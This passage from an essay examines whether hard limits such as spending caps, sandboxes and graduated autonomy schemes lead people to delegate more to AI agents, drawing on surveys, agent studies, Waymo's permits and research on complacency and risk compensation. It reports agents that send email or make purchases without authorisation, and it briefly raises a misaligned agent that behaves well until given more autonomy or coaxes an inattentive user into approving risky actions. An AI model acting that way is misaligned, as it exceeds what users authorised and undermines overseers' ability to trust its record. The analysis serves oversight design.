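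Wording makes a large difference. Visa surveyed 3,700 people in the US, Australia and New Zealand, and calculated that agents could replace 62% of online activity at the cart and checkout stage, such as adding items to a cart, filling in shipping information and applying discounts. Everyone surveyed already shopped online at least monthly and watched a video about AI-assisted shopping. Shimizu and colleagues cite a survey of 25,590 people by the consulting company Accenture that shows the same divide. In it, 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase autonomously.

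In Visa's survey, 54% of respondents also said they were not very likely or not at all likely to use an agent if they had no control over their data. This supports the idea that people need to feel in control before they will use agents, although the question was about data rather than money and respondents were only predicting their own behaviour.

Such predictions can be too high or too low. Forrester points out that Apple Pay is convenient and secure, yet more than a decade passed before one in four US online adults had used it for a purchase in the past three months. Consumers may adopt shopping agents just as slowly, or their discomfort may fade as the agents become familiar. Records of the spending caps people set and how often they raise them would be better evidence than any of these surveys.

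### Actions that others see or that cannot be undone

People consider more than money when they delegate everyday tasks. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, each of the 289 participants rated nine of 45 tasks by how much of the work they wanted an AI to do, from 0 for none to 4 for all of it. The average rating was 2.40 for travel, 2.37 for communication, 2.07 for personal finance and 1.51 for mental health. Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of these ratings. Each extra point on a five-point trust scale was associated with a rating 0.47 points higher.

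With trust held constant, concern about privacy had no association with how much people wanted to automate. This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' experiment, but if privacy concerns reduce trust, much of their effect would appear as an effect of trust. The survey respondents were also imagining an agent, while many participants in the experiment had just seen one reveal their secrets.

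The survey did not vary limits, but it asked people who wanted some automation how the AI should do the task. Only 8.8% of the usable answers mentioned keeping review, approval or the final decision. One of these participants wanted the AI to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment", which is when the agent would commit the user to someone else. When YouGov offered likely users a list of safeguards, 67% chose human review above a certain amount. Consumers, like developers, endorse safeguards more often than they suggest them unprompted.

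In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students completed five tasks with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The students rated how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting, both on five-point scales.

| Task | Stakes, as the researchers classed them | Trust | Wish for approval |
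|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | Low | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | Moderate | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a schedule | Low | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | High | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email stands out even though the assignment had higher stakes. For the assignment, the agent only identified the right file and checked for missing material, so the student could verify the answer before acting on it. But the agent wrote and sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students raised this as a concern. One had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought the agent should have been blocked from sending it until a person had reviewed the text.

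Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret: users accept that the agent did the work well but regret that it acted without their authorisation. The email also had the lowest success rating (3.70, compared with at least 4.30 for the other tasks), so worse output may explain part of the drop in trust. Worse output is less convincing as an explanation for the wish for approval, since most students thought the content was adequate or good.

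The email was both irreversible and visible to others, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge this and propose an experiment that varies them independently. Either could matter. Permanently deleting a private photo is irreversible, though nobody else sees it happen. If an agent posts an embarrassing comment, it may be able to delete it, but people may already have read it.

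The students used a test email account and invented documents, so the agent could do them no real harm, yet they still wanted it to ask before sending. They were probably answering as if the email were real, so this doesn't prove that containment fails to reassure people. In the final survey, they tended to agree that they would be comfortable with the agent only in a sandbox or low-risk setting (4.00 out of 5), and agreed more strongly that they preferred to approve important actions (4.60). They seemed to want both a sandbox and the chance to approve important actions.

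Purchases also differ in whether the user can undo them. Shimizu and colleagues asked 15 people to put themselves in the place of a described customer and judge 270 possible purchases of clothes and hotel stays, deciding whether the agent should refrain from buying, confirm first or buy automatically. In the most favourable cases, where the product suited the customer, could be returned and cost well below the customer's price ceiling, participants still withheld automatic purchase in 37 of 63 judgements. Two of the 15 had co-written the study, but the result was similar without them, at 25 of 45.

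When a purchase was final, nearly everyone chose to have the agent confirm first. Any two people gave the same answer 71% of the time in these cases, compared with 39% when only the price varied. So people disagreed about how much an agent should spend but largely agreed that it should ask before doing something they could not undo. But under the most permissive instructions, the models held back from only 17% of final-sale clothes purchases and 10% of non-refundable hotel bookings.

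A spending cap doesn't distinguish between purchases that can be returned and those that can't. Suppose an agent with a 100-dollar cap buys an 80-dollar jacket that doesn't fit. If the customer can return it for 8 dollars in shipping, roughly the cost in Shimizu and colleagues' cases, the customer loses 8 dollars and some time. If the sale is final, the customer loses 80 dollars, so *L* in the threshold rule is ten times as large, although the bank would approve both payments.

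An email has no price, so a spending cap doesn't cover it. The user can still set a hard limit by letting the agent write drafts but not send them. This brings back approval for the one step where the students most wanted it, while the agent does the rest of the work without asking. An email service could also hold each message for a few minutes so that the user can cancel it, but this would help only if the user looked at the message in time.

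### Limits that differ from person to person

A single spending cap also can't account for differences in which purchases people would let an agent make. One of Shimizu and colleagues' participants might let the agent buy anything returnable, while another might want to check every unusually cheap offer. The researchers therefore fitted a simple statistical model to each person's judgements. After 30 to 40 judgements, the model correctly predicted whether that person would allow an automatic purchase in a median of 79% of new cases across participants. The participants were judging on behalf of invented customers and had no money at risk, so their real limits may be different or less consistent.

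Shimizu and colleagues also turned each person's pattern into written instructions for the agent, such as to ask first when a product could not be returned. All 16 models then made fewer unauthorised purchases. The rate fell by 35 percentage points on average, but it was still 11% for the best model and 48% for the worst. Each model was tested on the same cases that had produced the instructions, so the results on new purchases could be worse. The instructions were a soft constraint. A payment system could turn some of them into hard limits, though not a rule about taste. For instance, it could decline non-refundable bookings if sellers reported their refund terms reliably.

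One participant judged all 270 cases, which allowed a test of whether a rule for clothes would also work for hotels. Predictions for this person were right 83–91% of the time within either category but only 31–32% of the time across categories, which is no better than guessing among three options. Someone who wanted an agent to learn their limits would have to make several dozen decisions about clothes and then start again with hotels.

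## Granting autonomy in stages

An organisation can keep a new agent under close control and give it more authority as it does well, much as many firms treat new employees. Hard limits could then increase autonomy over time, because they make an early trial safe enough to run, and a good result justifies looser limits. But good conduct within a limit may reveal little about what the agent would do outside it.

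### Five roles for the user

Graduated schemes need a scale of levels. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published an early ten-level scale in 1978 for remotely operated undersea vehicles. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* has five levels, each named after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent for help |
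| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and acts |
| 4 | Approver | Responds when the agent is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off |

A level 4 approver has less to do than a developer who answers Claude Code's ordinary prompts, because a level 4 agent rarely requests approval. Feng, McDonald and Zhang worry that such a user will stop paying attention and approve everything. They also think that the risks of level 5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but that a sandbox or another closed environment may justify building them. This applies the claim about constraints and autonomy to institutions, but it is advice rather than evidence that anyone has acted on it.

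Feng, McDonald and Zhang also propose autonomy certificates. A government agency or another outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", which argues with evidence that the agent never acts above that level. The certifier would then run its own tests. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to renew it.

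To find an agent's level, a tester would let it attempt a set of tasks alone, then add human help step by step until it succeeded often enough. This would measure how much help the agent needs, not how much damage it could do. A level 3 certificate would mean that the agent consults its user, which doesn't make it safe. The certified level would be a hard constraint only if software outside the model blocked actions above it.

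### Earning and losing a promotion

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes rules for moving an agent between levels of autonomy. The agent has a separate level for each skill, so it might answer customers' questions alone while a person still approves its refunds. It starts by watching a professional work. Once a person authorises it, it writes drafts that have no outside effect, and a person reviews every one. At the next level it prepares real outputs, which a person approves before they take effect. At the highest level it acts alone and a person handles the exceptions.

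After the drafting stage begins, each promotion depends on the correction rate, ρ, which is the share of outputs that a person had to correct in a round of work. The agent qualifies in round *t* if

ρ(*t*) < ρ(*t* − 3) and ρ(*t*) ≤ τ,

where τ is a threshold that the organisation chooses. The agent must therefore have improved over three rounds and must now need few corrections. If the organisation has a reliable automatic scorer, enough of the outputs must also reach a minimum score. Even then, the agent moves up only if a person authorises it. Demotion doesn't need a person. The system lowers the agent's level when the correction rate exceeds a second threshold, or when requests become too unlike the ones the agent knows.

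Suppose an online shop has an agent that handles refunds, and each round is 50 refunds. The agent needs a correction rate of 4% or less for promotion, and the system demotes it if the rate is above 10%. The payment provider also enforces a hard limit by declining any refund over 100 dollars that the agent issues.

| Rounds | What the agent may do | Correction rate in each round | What happens next |
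|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Write drafts | 18%, 12%, 8%, 4% | The owner promotes it |
| 5–7 | Issue refunds that the owner approves | 8%, 6%, 2% | The owner promotes it |
| 8–9 | Issue refunds alone | 4%, 14% | The system demotes it |
| 10–12 | Issue refunds that the owner approves | 10%, 6%, 4% | The owner promotes it again |

Before round 9, the shop began selling furniture, which has different return rules. Customers' messages looked much the same, so the system didn't flag them as unfamiliar. The agent got seven refunds wrong before the system demoted it, and the payment limit capped the loss at 700 dollars. Demotion comes only after mistakes, so the shop needs the hard limit as well as the promotion rules.

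The rules also leave a lot to luck. An agent that makes mistakes in 8% of refunds has about a 23% chance of making two or fewer in a round of 50. Leaving aside the requirement to improve, its chance of meeting the 4% threshold at least once in four rounds is about 64%. Once promoted, it would often stay below the demotion threshold. Longer rounds would reduce the role of luck but delay every promotion. But an agent that never needed a correction can't improve on zero, so it will never qualify if the shop applies the formula literally.

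Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate can also mean the reviewer has stopped checking. In Anthropic's study, testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the shop's owner caught mistakes at that rate and the agent got 29% of its refunds wrong, the recorded correction rate would be only 4%. Weber and Taneja recommend occasionally planting errors to see whether the reviewer notices. If the owner catches four of ten planted mistakes, the agent's true error rate is probably about two and a half times the recorded one.

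Evidence also becomes scarcer after promotion. The example assumes that the owner still checks every refund, but avoiding that work is one of the main reasons to let the agent act alone. *The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) therefore puts a level between approving everything and leaving the agent alone, at which a person checks a sample. If the owner sampled five of the 50 refunds in round 9, the chance of finding at least one of the mistakes would be only about 55%.

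Larsen and Moghaddam also keep some actions, such as hiring decisions and large refunds, behind approval however well the agent has done elsewhere. Only a person can raise a skill's level, and ordinary software outside the model checks that level before each external action, so the level is a hard constraint. Larsen and Moghaddam do not specify how good the results should be before a person raises the level.

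### Levels that depend on accountability

Autonomy can also be based on something other than a good record. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme from the oil company ExxonMobil that limits an agent's autonomy according to how much accountability the organisation is willing to accept. Reviewers first rate what the agent can do on a scale from 1 to 5, which sets the highest level of autonomy they may allow. They then choose a lower level if the risk at that level is unacceptable.

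ExxonMobil has applied the scheme to two systems. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could work towards a goal without step-by-step supervision (level 4), but ExxonMobil runs it under supervision (level 3) because a badly managed repair could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It could act under supervision, but ExxonMobil only lets it give advice, because engineers can't easily verify its conclusions and can't undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

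Under Weber and Taneja's rules, an adviser with a long record of good recommendations could earn the right to act. At ExxonMobil the same record might not be enough, because one irreversible mistake could still do too much damage. The company would be more likely to let the agent act on tasks where software could check its answers and people could reverse its actions. Zheng and colleagues write that an organisation could move an agent from advice to supervised action as the organisation gets better at reversing mistakes. This supports the institutional version of the claim, since the safeguard would allow the added autonomy. But both systems operate below the level of autonomy they're capable of, and Zheng and colleagues don't report a case in which a new safeguard led ExxonMobil to raise that level.

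No one has tested whether any of these schemes makes users grant more autonomy. Feng, McDonald and Zhang's levels and Larsen and Moghaddam's four steps are proposals. ExxonMobil uses its scheme, but Zheng and colleagues don't compare its results with another approach. Weber and Taneja ran a small pilot with 40 to 60 prompts per condition, in which one model wrote answers and another scored them. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the researchers gave the first model guidance based on a professional's methods. The pilot didn't test promotion, and no users judged the results. In practice, many people promote their agents without setting a standard that the agent must meet. For example, Claude Code users use auto-approve more often as they gain experience.

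### What good conduct inside a limit reveals

All schemes that give an agent more autonomy based on its record assume that its past conduct predicts what it will do with more freedom. Research on contracts gives a reason to doubt this. In 2002 the management researchers Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan published experiments in which people played games that required them to trust a partner. When partners cooperated under a binding contract, participants credited the contract and not the partner, so cooperation did little to build trust. They were more likely to credit the partner when the contract was non-binding. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers* gives the example of two companies that agree to avoid a cheap but polluting process. If they sign a formal contract, each may assume that the other complies only because of the contract.

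*How Contracts Influence Trust and Distrust* (Lumineau, 2017) describes a long debate over whether contracts undermine trust. Some researchers argue that a contract helps partners learn about each other by making their roles clear, and studies have supported both sides.

Only part of this research applies to software. Kuwabara's *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?* cites a growing number of studies in which enforcement weakened people's own motivation to cooperate. There is no obvious reason to expect a sandbox to have that effect on an AI agent. But Malhotra and Murnighan's result concerns how people judge someone else, and users could judge an agent the same way. If users credit the sandbox for every good result, they may delegate freely inside it but never become willing to loosen it, so the sandbox would increase autonomy only up to a point.

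Such users may be right. Suppose an owner is 90% confident that an agent is sound, meaning that it never attempts anything harmful, and that an unsound agent attempts something harmful in 5% of tasks. An unsound agent has only a 4.6% chance of completing 60 tasks without a harmful attempt, so after 60 clean tasks the owner should be about 99.5% confident. But if a limit silently blocks every harmful attempt, sound and unsound agents produce the same clean record, and the owner should remain 90% confident. If the limit hides half of the attempts, the owner should be about 97.6% confident after 60 clean tasks.

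The owner can recover most of this evidence by recording what the limit blocks. An agent may attempt a forbidden action without knowing that a sandbox will stop it, whereas a partner who has signed a binding contract has little reason to try to cheat. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, 720 needed a decision about crossing the sandbox boundary, and each gave some indication of what the agent would have done without a sandbox. Records are less useful if the agent knows about the limit and adapts to it, and an agent that behaved well only until it was granted more autonomy would pass every trial. Feng, McDonald and Zhang also suggest that a misaligned agent might gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions.

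The main counterargument is that limits make trials cheap. The agent in the threshold example, which fails in 0.5% of tasks, has about a 95% chance of failing at least once in 600. With the cap, the owner pays 1,000 dollars to find this out. Supervising all 600 tasks would also reveal it, but would cost 12,000 dollars.

Removing the cap safely takes far more evidence. The owner should delegate without it only if the failure rate is below 0.04%, and needs about 7,500 tasks in a row without a failure to be 95% confident of that. Few individual users will ever reach that number. When failures are rare but very costly, a cap is therefore more likely to stay in place than to be a step towards unlimited authority.

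Trials under a limit are informative if the agent faces the same kind of decision inside the limit as outside it, only with less at stake. If an agent has correctly judged 500 refunds below 100 dollars, its owner has some evidence of how it would judge a refund of 150 dollars under the same return policy. A trial provides no such evidence when the limit removes the decision altogether. For example, the owner can't learn whether an agent would delete the data in a database if the agent doesn't have the password. Expanding the agent's authority in small steps also helps, because its new work will then resemble the work on which the owner judged it.

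A good record can also stop applying when circumstances change. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a system that tracks the conditions each piece of evidence depends on. A trading agent might earn the right to trade without approval by passing tests in calm markets. If markets then become chaotic, the test results are still accurate but no longer apply, so the system lowers the agent's limits or requires approval, even though the agent hasn't changed. The agent can regain its authority when the evidence applies again.

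With this approach, the refund agent's shop could have required approval as soon as it started selling furniture, before the agent made its seven mistakes. But someone would first have had to record that the agent got its good results when the shop sold no furniture. Shajari has tested the system only with simulated trades.

### Driverless taxis

California has put driverless cars through similar stages. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires a manufacturer to test with a safety driver and then without one before applying to offer a commercial service. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced a minimum of 50,000 test miles in each phase for light vehicles. Manufacturers also have to prepare a safety case, and the DMV can limit where, how fast and in what weather their cars drive.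 A California State Assembly paper counted 36 companies with permits to test with a driver, six with permits to test without one, and three with permits to deploy driverless cars.

Fifty thousand miles of driving is too little to show that a car is safer than a human driver. According to Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, human drivers in its cities have about 3.9 injury crashes per million miles on surface streets. A car only as safe as those drivers would have about an 82% chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash. Early permission must therefore depend heavily on the safety case, on limits to where the car may drive and, in the first phase, on the safety driver. The safety driver provides less protection than one might expect, because people tend to pay less attention when a car does much of the driving.

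Waymo's later record is much stronger evidence. Waymo says it had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports on an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which covered about 50 million earlier miles. The study found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile across four cities, although Waymo's rate in Austin was higher than that of human drivers.

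CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reports that the DMV also enlarged the area where Waymo may operate in California. By then, Waymo was providing more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County. This sequence fits the idea that regulators widen an operator's limits in response to a good record.

Even a record this long is only a partial guide to future risk. In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang (2026) calculated that an insurer estimating Waymo's crash rate in each of four cities should give the city's own record a weight of 0.12 to 0.46 and the average across cities the remaining weight. The cars' record in one city therefore helps predict their crashes in another. But Jang estimates that Waymo would need to operate in about twelve cities before the data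 could show whether a detailed measure of similarity between cities improves the predictions. Each software update can also change the risk, which makes older miles less informative.

Freeways differ from city streets more than most cities differ from one another. Waymo had driven on California freeways for years before it began offering public rides on them in November 2025. Holt (2026) reports in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that Waymo paused those rides in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction, and resumed them in July. On 5 November three more cars entered a closure on Highway 101, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

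On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless service from California's freeways. The DMV cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said that the Highway 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions. Rides on city streets continued, and Waymo also stopped freeway rides in other states, where the DMV has no authority (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

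Waymo's excellent safety record didn't protect its access to freeways. Its published comparison with human drivers up to December 2025 used human crash rates that excluded freeways, and injury counts wouldn't show that a car had driven into an empty construction zone. So the DMV had good reason to judge the freeway service on what happened on freeways.

The boundary probably explains more of the early permission, when there were too few miles to prove much, and the record more of the later expansion. We can't measure how much each contributed, because California has always attached limits to its permission, so there is no comparable company that received permission on its record alone.

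The boundary also allowed the DMV to withdraw only part of the permission. In 2023, by contrast, the DMV suspended the entire driverless operation of Cruise, a rival company (The Truth About Cars, *California DMV Suspends Cruise Driverless Vehicle Permits*). The cases aren't equivalent, since a Cruise car had dragged and seriously injured a pedestrian. Still, regulators may be more willing to grant autonomy if they can withdraw part of it without shutting down the rest.

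Some limits on a driverless taxi are harder than others. Waymo can keep its cars off freeways by removing freeways from their permitted routes, but the cars have to recognise a temporary closure from cones, signs and barriers, and they sometimes fail. California's new rules partly address this for emergencies by letting local officials send manufacturers an electronic boundary around the area. The manufacturer must direct its cars to leave the area within two minutes. A similar system for construction zones would make the cars less dependent on recognising cones, if road crews reported every closure accurately.

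Before the DMV reopens the freeways to Waymo's driverless cars, the company has to prove that they can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. Much of that evidence will have to come from freeways, where Waymo is still testing with trained specialists behind the wheel.

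## What older automation and road safety show about complacency

A specialist behind the wheel of a self-driving car has to stay alert while a good system does nearly all the driving, which people find difficult. Researchers studied this problem in cockpits and cars long before AI agents existed, and they described two ways a safeguard can make people careless. In complacency, people pay less attention to a system because it seems to work without their supervision. In risk compensation, people give up part of the added safety for something else they want, such as speed or convenience, sometimes without realising it.

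A developer is complacent if they stop reading an agent's changes because nothing has gone wrong for weeks. They are compensating if they skip the reading to save time because the sandbox is on. A reminder might get a complacent developer to pay attention again, but it gives a compensating developer no reason to reverse a deliberate choice.

### Trust in the safeguard and trust in the agent

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. It distinguishes trust from reliance, which is behaviour. An operator may trust an automatic system and still leave it off because switching it on takes too much effort.

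Trust can be poorly calibrated in either direction. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted its navigation system too much. When the system malfunctioned, they let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Some paper mill operators trusted automation too little and rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them. Trust can also have poor resolution, which means it doesn't distinguish finely between levels of capability. For example, a user's confidence might hardly change when an agent's success rate falls from 99% to 80%.

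Specificity is how closely trust follows one part of a system (functional specificity) or the system's state at one moment. It matters a great deal for a sandboxed agent because the user depends on both the operating system, which rarely fails to block writes outside the project folder, and the model, which fairly often makes mistakes in the code it writes. A user whose trust has high functional specificity relies on the sandbox to protect the rest of the computer but still reads the code. If functional specificity is low, the user trusts the product as a whole, so months without a lost file also make the code seem more reliable.

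Lee and See describe how people judge automation by its performance, the process that produces that performance and its designers' purpose, and infer one of these from another. Someone who sees a clean record may therefore conclude that the agent has good judgement, when the sandbox actually blocked its bad attempts.

The research on contracts found the opposite: participants credited the binding contract rather than their partner. The difference may depend on how noticeable the limit is. Two people who sign a contract know that it constrains them both, but a developer may forget about a sandbox that seldom blocks anything. If so, people would be most likely to extend their trust in a limit to the agent itself when the limit rarely gets in their way.

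Temporal specificity matters when a limit fails, for example when Claude Code's sandbox doesn't start. A developer whose trust reflects only the past few months won't supervise more closely that day than on any other.

### Watching a system that rarely needs help

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Across two experiments, 40 people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. In the main task, they tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the gauges and corrected malfunctions. Participants had to catch the malfunctions that the software missed.

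*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the first of these experiments, which had 24 participants. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. In one condition, the software caught the same number in every block, 14 for half the participants and 9 for the rest. In the other, it alternated between 14 and 9. The researchers told everyone to concentrate on the manual tasks, but warned them that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

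After the fourth block, participants whose software alternated caught more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed. Detection stayed low among those whose software was consistent, and the gap was already significant in the second block. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the participants who had used consistent software improved but still didn't catch up.

People whose software caught only 9 of 16 malfunctions were not significantly more alert than those whose software caught 14. Consistency seems to have reduced alertness more than reliability did, although the experiment was small and could have missed a moderate effect of reliability. A sandbox is also highly consistent, so it may reduce alertness in the same way.

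Lee and See cite a related experiment with consistent software in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught 53.4% of failures, while those who scored low caught 18.7%. So users who say they trust an agent are not necessarily the ones who watch it least.

In the 1993 paper, participants who had only the gauges to watch were very efficient at catching failures, whether or not the software was consistent. Participants became complacent when they had other work to do at the same time. So a developer who does nothing but watch one agent may stay alert, but one who answers email while several agents run probably won't.

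*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the research, reached a similar conclusion about workload. It found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not overcome it. The review also covered automation bias, in which people miss a problem because a decision aid did not flag it, or follow the aid's advice when that advice is wrong. Training and instructions did not prevent this bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. A company that responds to careless approvals with a training course or a second approver may therefore gain less than it expects.

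Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) describes a simulator study in which drivers approached a stationary queue, which the system could not handle. Although the drivers knew its limitations, those using it reacted too late and hit the queue more often than those without it. In another study, 4 of 12 drivers hit the vehicle ahead when the system failed. On a test track, 18 drivers had to brake when they saw the brake lights of the car in front, and they braked in time about a third less often with the system on.

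The queue is a good example of a harm that the automation did not cover. The cruise control worked as designed, but the drivers still crashed, even though they had been told it would not handle a queue.

Newer cars can also steer, which leaves the driver with little to do except watch. In simulators, drivers of such cars detect fewer hazards as the drive goes on, and fewer still when they can't predict where a hazard will appear. They also report high workload and stress, so laziness alone doesn't explain their lapses.

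Many of these cars remind the driver to hold the wheel or look at the road. The driver's response can confirm that someone is there, but a driver can touch the wheel without thinking about the traffic, much as a developer can approve a command without reading it. Responding out of habit is harder when a camera tracks the driver's eyes, but the camera still can't detect whether the driver has understood what is ahead. Reminders are therefore weak protection against hazards that the car can't handle.

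### Spending the added safety

In 1938, two researchers argued that better brakes would not by themselves make driving safer, because drivers would learn the new stopping distance and keep the same relative margin. The economist Sam Peltzman later tested a broader version of this idea on safety rules the United States introduced in the 1960s, which required seat belts and other protective equipment in all new cars. In Chicago Booth Review (2016), he explains that he compared the actual death rate with an estimate of what it would have been without the rules, and found no benefit.

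Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that drivers respond to safety devices by driving faster. Driving faster saves time but increases the risk of death. A seat belt makes any given speed less dangerous for the driver, so a rational driver will go somewhat faster. The theory doesn't predict how much faster, and the driver may still end up safer than before. In Peltzman's data, however, the safety gains seemed to disappear completely, and some of the deaths shifted from drivers to pedestrians.

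Drivers would have to behave much more dangerously to cancel out the whole benefit of a seat belt. Vrolix cites estimates that a belt reduces a front-seat occupant's risk of being killed by 40–50%. If the reduction is 45% and belted drivers crash 10% more often, their risk of death still falls by about 40%. They would have to crash 82% more often to lose the whole benefit. But the belt doesn't protect pedestrians, so if drivers also hit 10% more of them, pedestrians' risk rises by 10%. A small amount of compensation can therefore leave the people a safeguard covers much safer while putting others at greater risk.

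Most later research supports a partial offset. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977) cites several other researchers who had found large reductions in occupant deaths. In *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, Crandall and Graham (1984) found some compensation, but the equipment's direct benefit far outweighed it. After Britain made belts compulsory in 1983, casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. Vrolix notes that the researchers who calculated these figures did not rule out other causes. In Newfoundland, drivers did not go faster or follow more closely after a belt law took effect.

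These results also count against a stronger theory, the psychologist Gerald Wilde's risk homeostasis. Wilde argued that people adjust their behaviour until the danger they perceive returns to a level they accept, so protection alone has no lasting effect. His followers often cite Sweden's switch to driving on the right in 1967, when accidents fell sharply while the new arrangement felt dangerous, then returned to their earlier rate within about a year. But seat belts produced a lasting fall in deaths, which contradicts the theory. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (2023), on behaviour during the pandemic, also provides evidence against it. The paper finds that people kept less distance from someone in a mask, but that any compensation was at best partial.

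The best evidence for a large offset comes from taxis in Munich. In *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) randomly assigned drivers to taxis that were identical except that some had anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking so that the driver can keep steering during a hard stop. Random assignment meant that the more cautious drivers couldn't choose the safer cars.

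The taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents, although the difference was not statistically significant. Their drivers went faster, took corners more sharply, kept to their lane less accurately and more often forced other road users to take evasive action. In another year of records, the two groups had similar accident rates overall, but the taxis with anti-lock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most. A separate study in Oslo found that taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes stayed 2.2 seconds behind the vehicle in front, compared with 2.8 seconds for those without, a difference of ten metres at 60 kilometres an hour.

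Accident totals alone can exaggerate how much drivers compensate for safer cars by taking more risks. In five American states, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32% less likely to hit the car in front on wet roads but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. A car that stops more quickly gives the driver behind less time to react, so rear collisions could rise even if drivers with anti-lock brakes were just as careful as before. The Munich study is more convincing because it also recorded how people drove.

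Drivers may compensate more for anti-lock brakes than for seat belts because they feel the difference whenever they brake hard, whereas they feel a belt's benefit only in a crash. Having previously gone without the protection may also matter. In a go-cart experiment, people drove faster when they put on a belt after first driving without one. A developer who switches on a sandbox after months of approval prompts may likewise react more than one who has always had it.

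Compensation might even extend to risks that a safeguard can't reduce. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, gave participants either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap to wear and told them it held an eye tracker. The people in helmets took more risks in laboratory tasks where a helmet offered no protection. If sandboxes had this effect, a developer might become bolder about publishing code as well as running commands.

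We shouldn't expect a large effect outside the laboratory, though. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (2023) reviews research on cyclists, in which some studies link helmets to faster or riskier riding and others find no effect on speed. It also cites a meta-analysis that found helmets reduced injuries, with little evidence of harm.

### When people compensate

In his 2000 Haddon Memorial Lecture, James Hedlund described risk compensation as using up added safety through riskier actions. He proposed four conditions, summarised by Vrolix, that make it more likely: people notice the safeguard, it changes their task or makes them feel safer, they have a motive to behave differently, and they are free to do so.

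| Condition | Sandbox | Spending cap |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Obvious to a developer whose approval prompts disappear, less so if the sandbox runs on a company's servers | Obvious to a customer who sets the cap, otherwise hidden until the bank declines a payment |
| Effect | Large, because the agent stops less often and the developer can leave | Small for purchases below the cap, though the customer may worry less about the worst case |
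| Motive | Strong, because reading code takes a long time | Weaker, because checking an order takes seconds and some people enjoy choosing |
| Control | High, because a developer can skim the code even if an employer fixes the settings | High if the agent can buy alone, lower if each purchase needs confirmation |

By these conditions, a sandbox that replaces approval prompts is likely to lead to more risk compensation than a spending cap. The cap could still be a problem if it changes the customer's motive. Someone who handles 50 small orders a week for an office would save a lot of time by not checking them, but could miss a run of bad purchases like the forty orders.

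Hedlund also gives rules of thumb for when not to expect compensation. For example, people are unlikely to compensate for a safeguard they don't notice. A company could therefore keep users careful by hiding a limit. But the behavioural version of the claim depends on users noticing the limit, because a hidden one can't lead anybody to delegate more. Noticing it also makes users more likely to be careless.

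The control condition gives employers some influence. If a company requires a developer to run the agent in a sandbox and have a colleague approve every change to live systems, the developer can't cut back on reviews because the sandbox offers protection, though the colleague can still approve changes without reading them.

### When designers compensate

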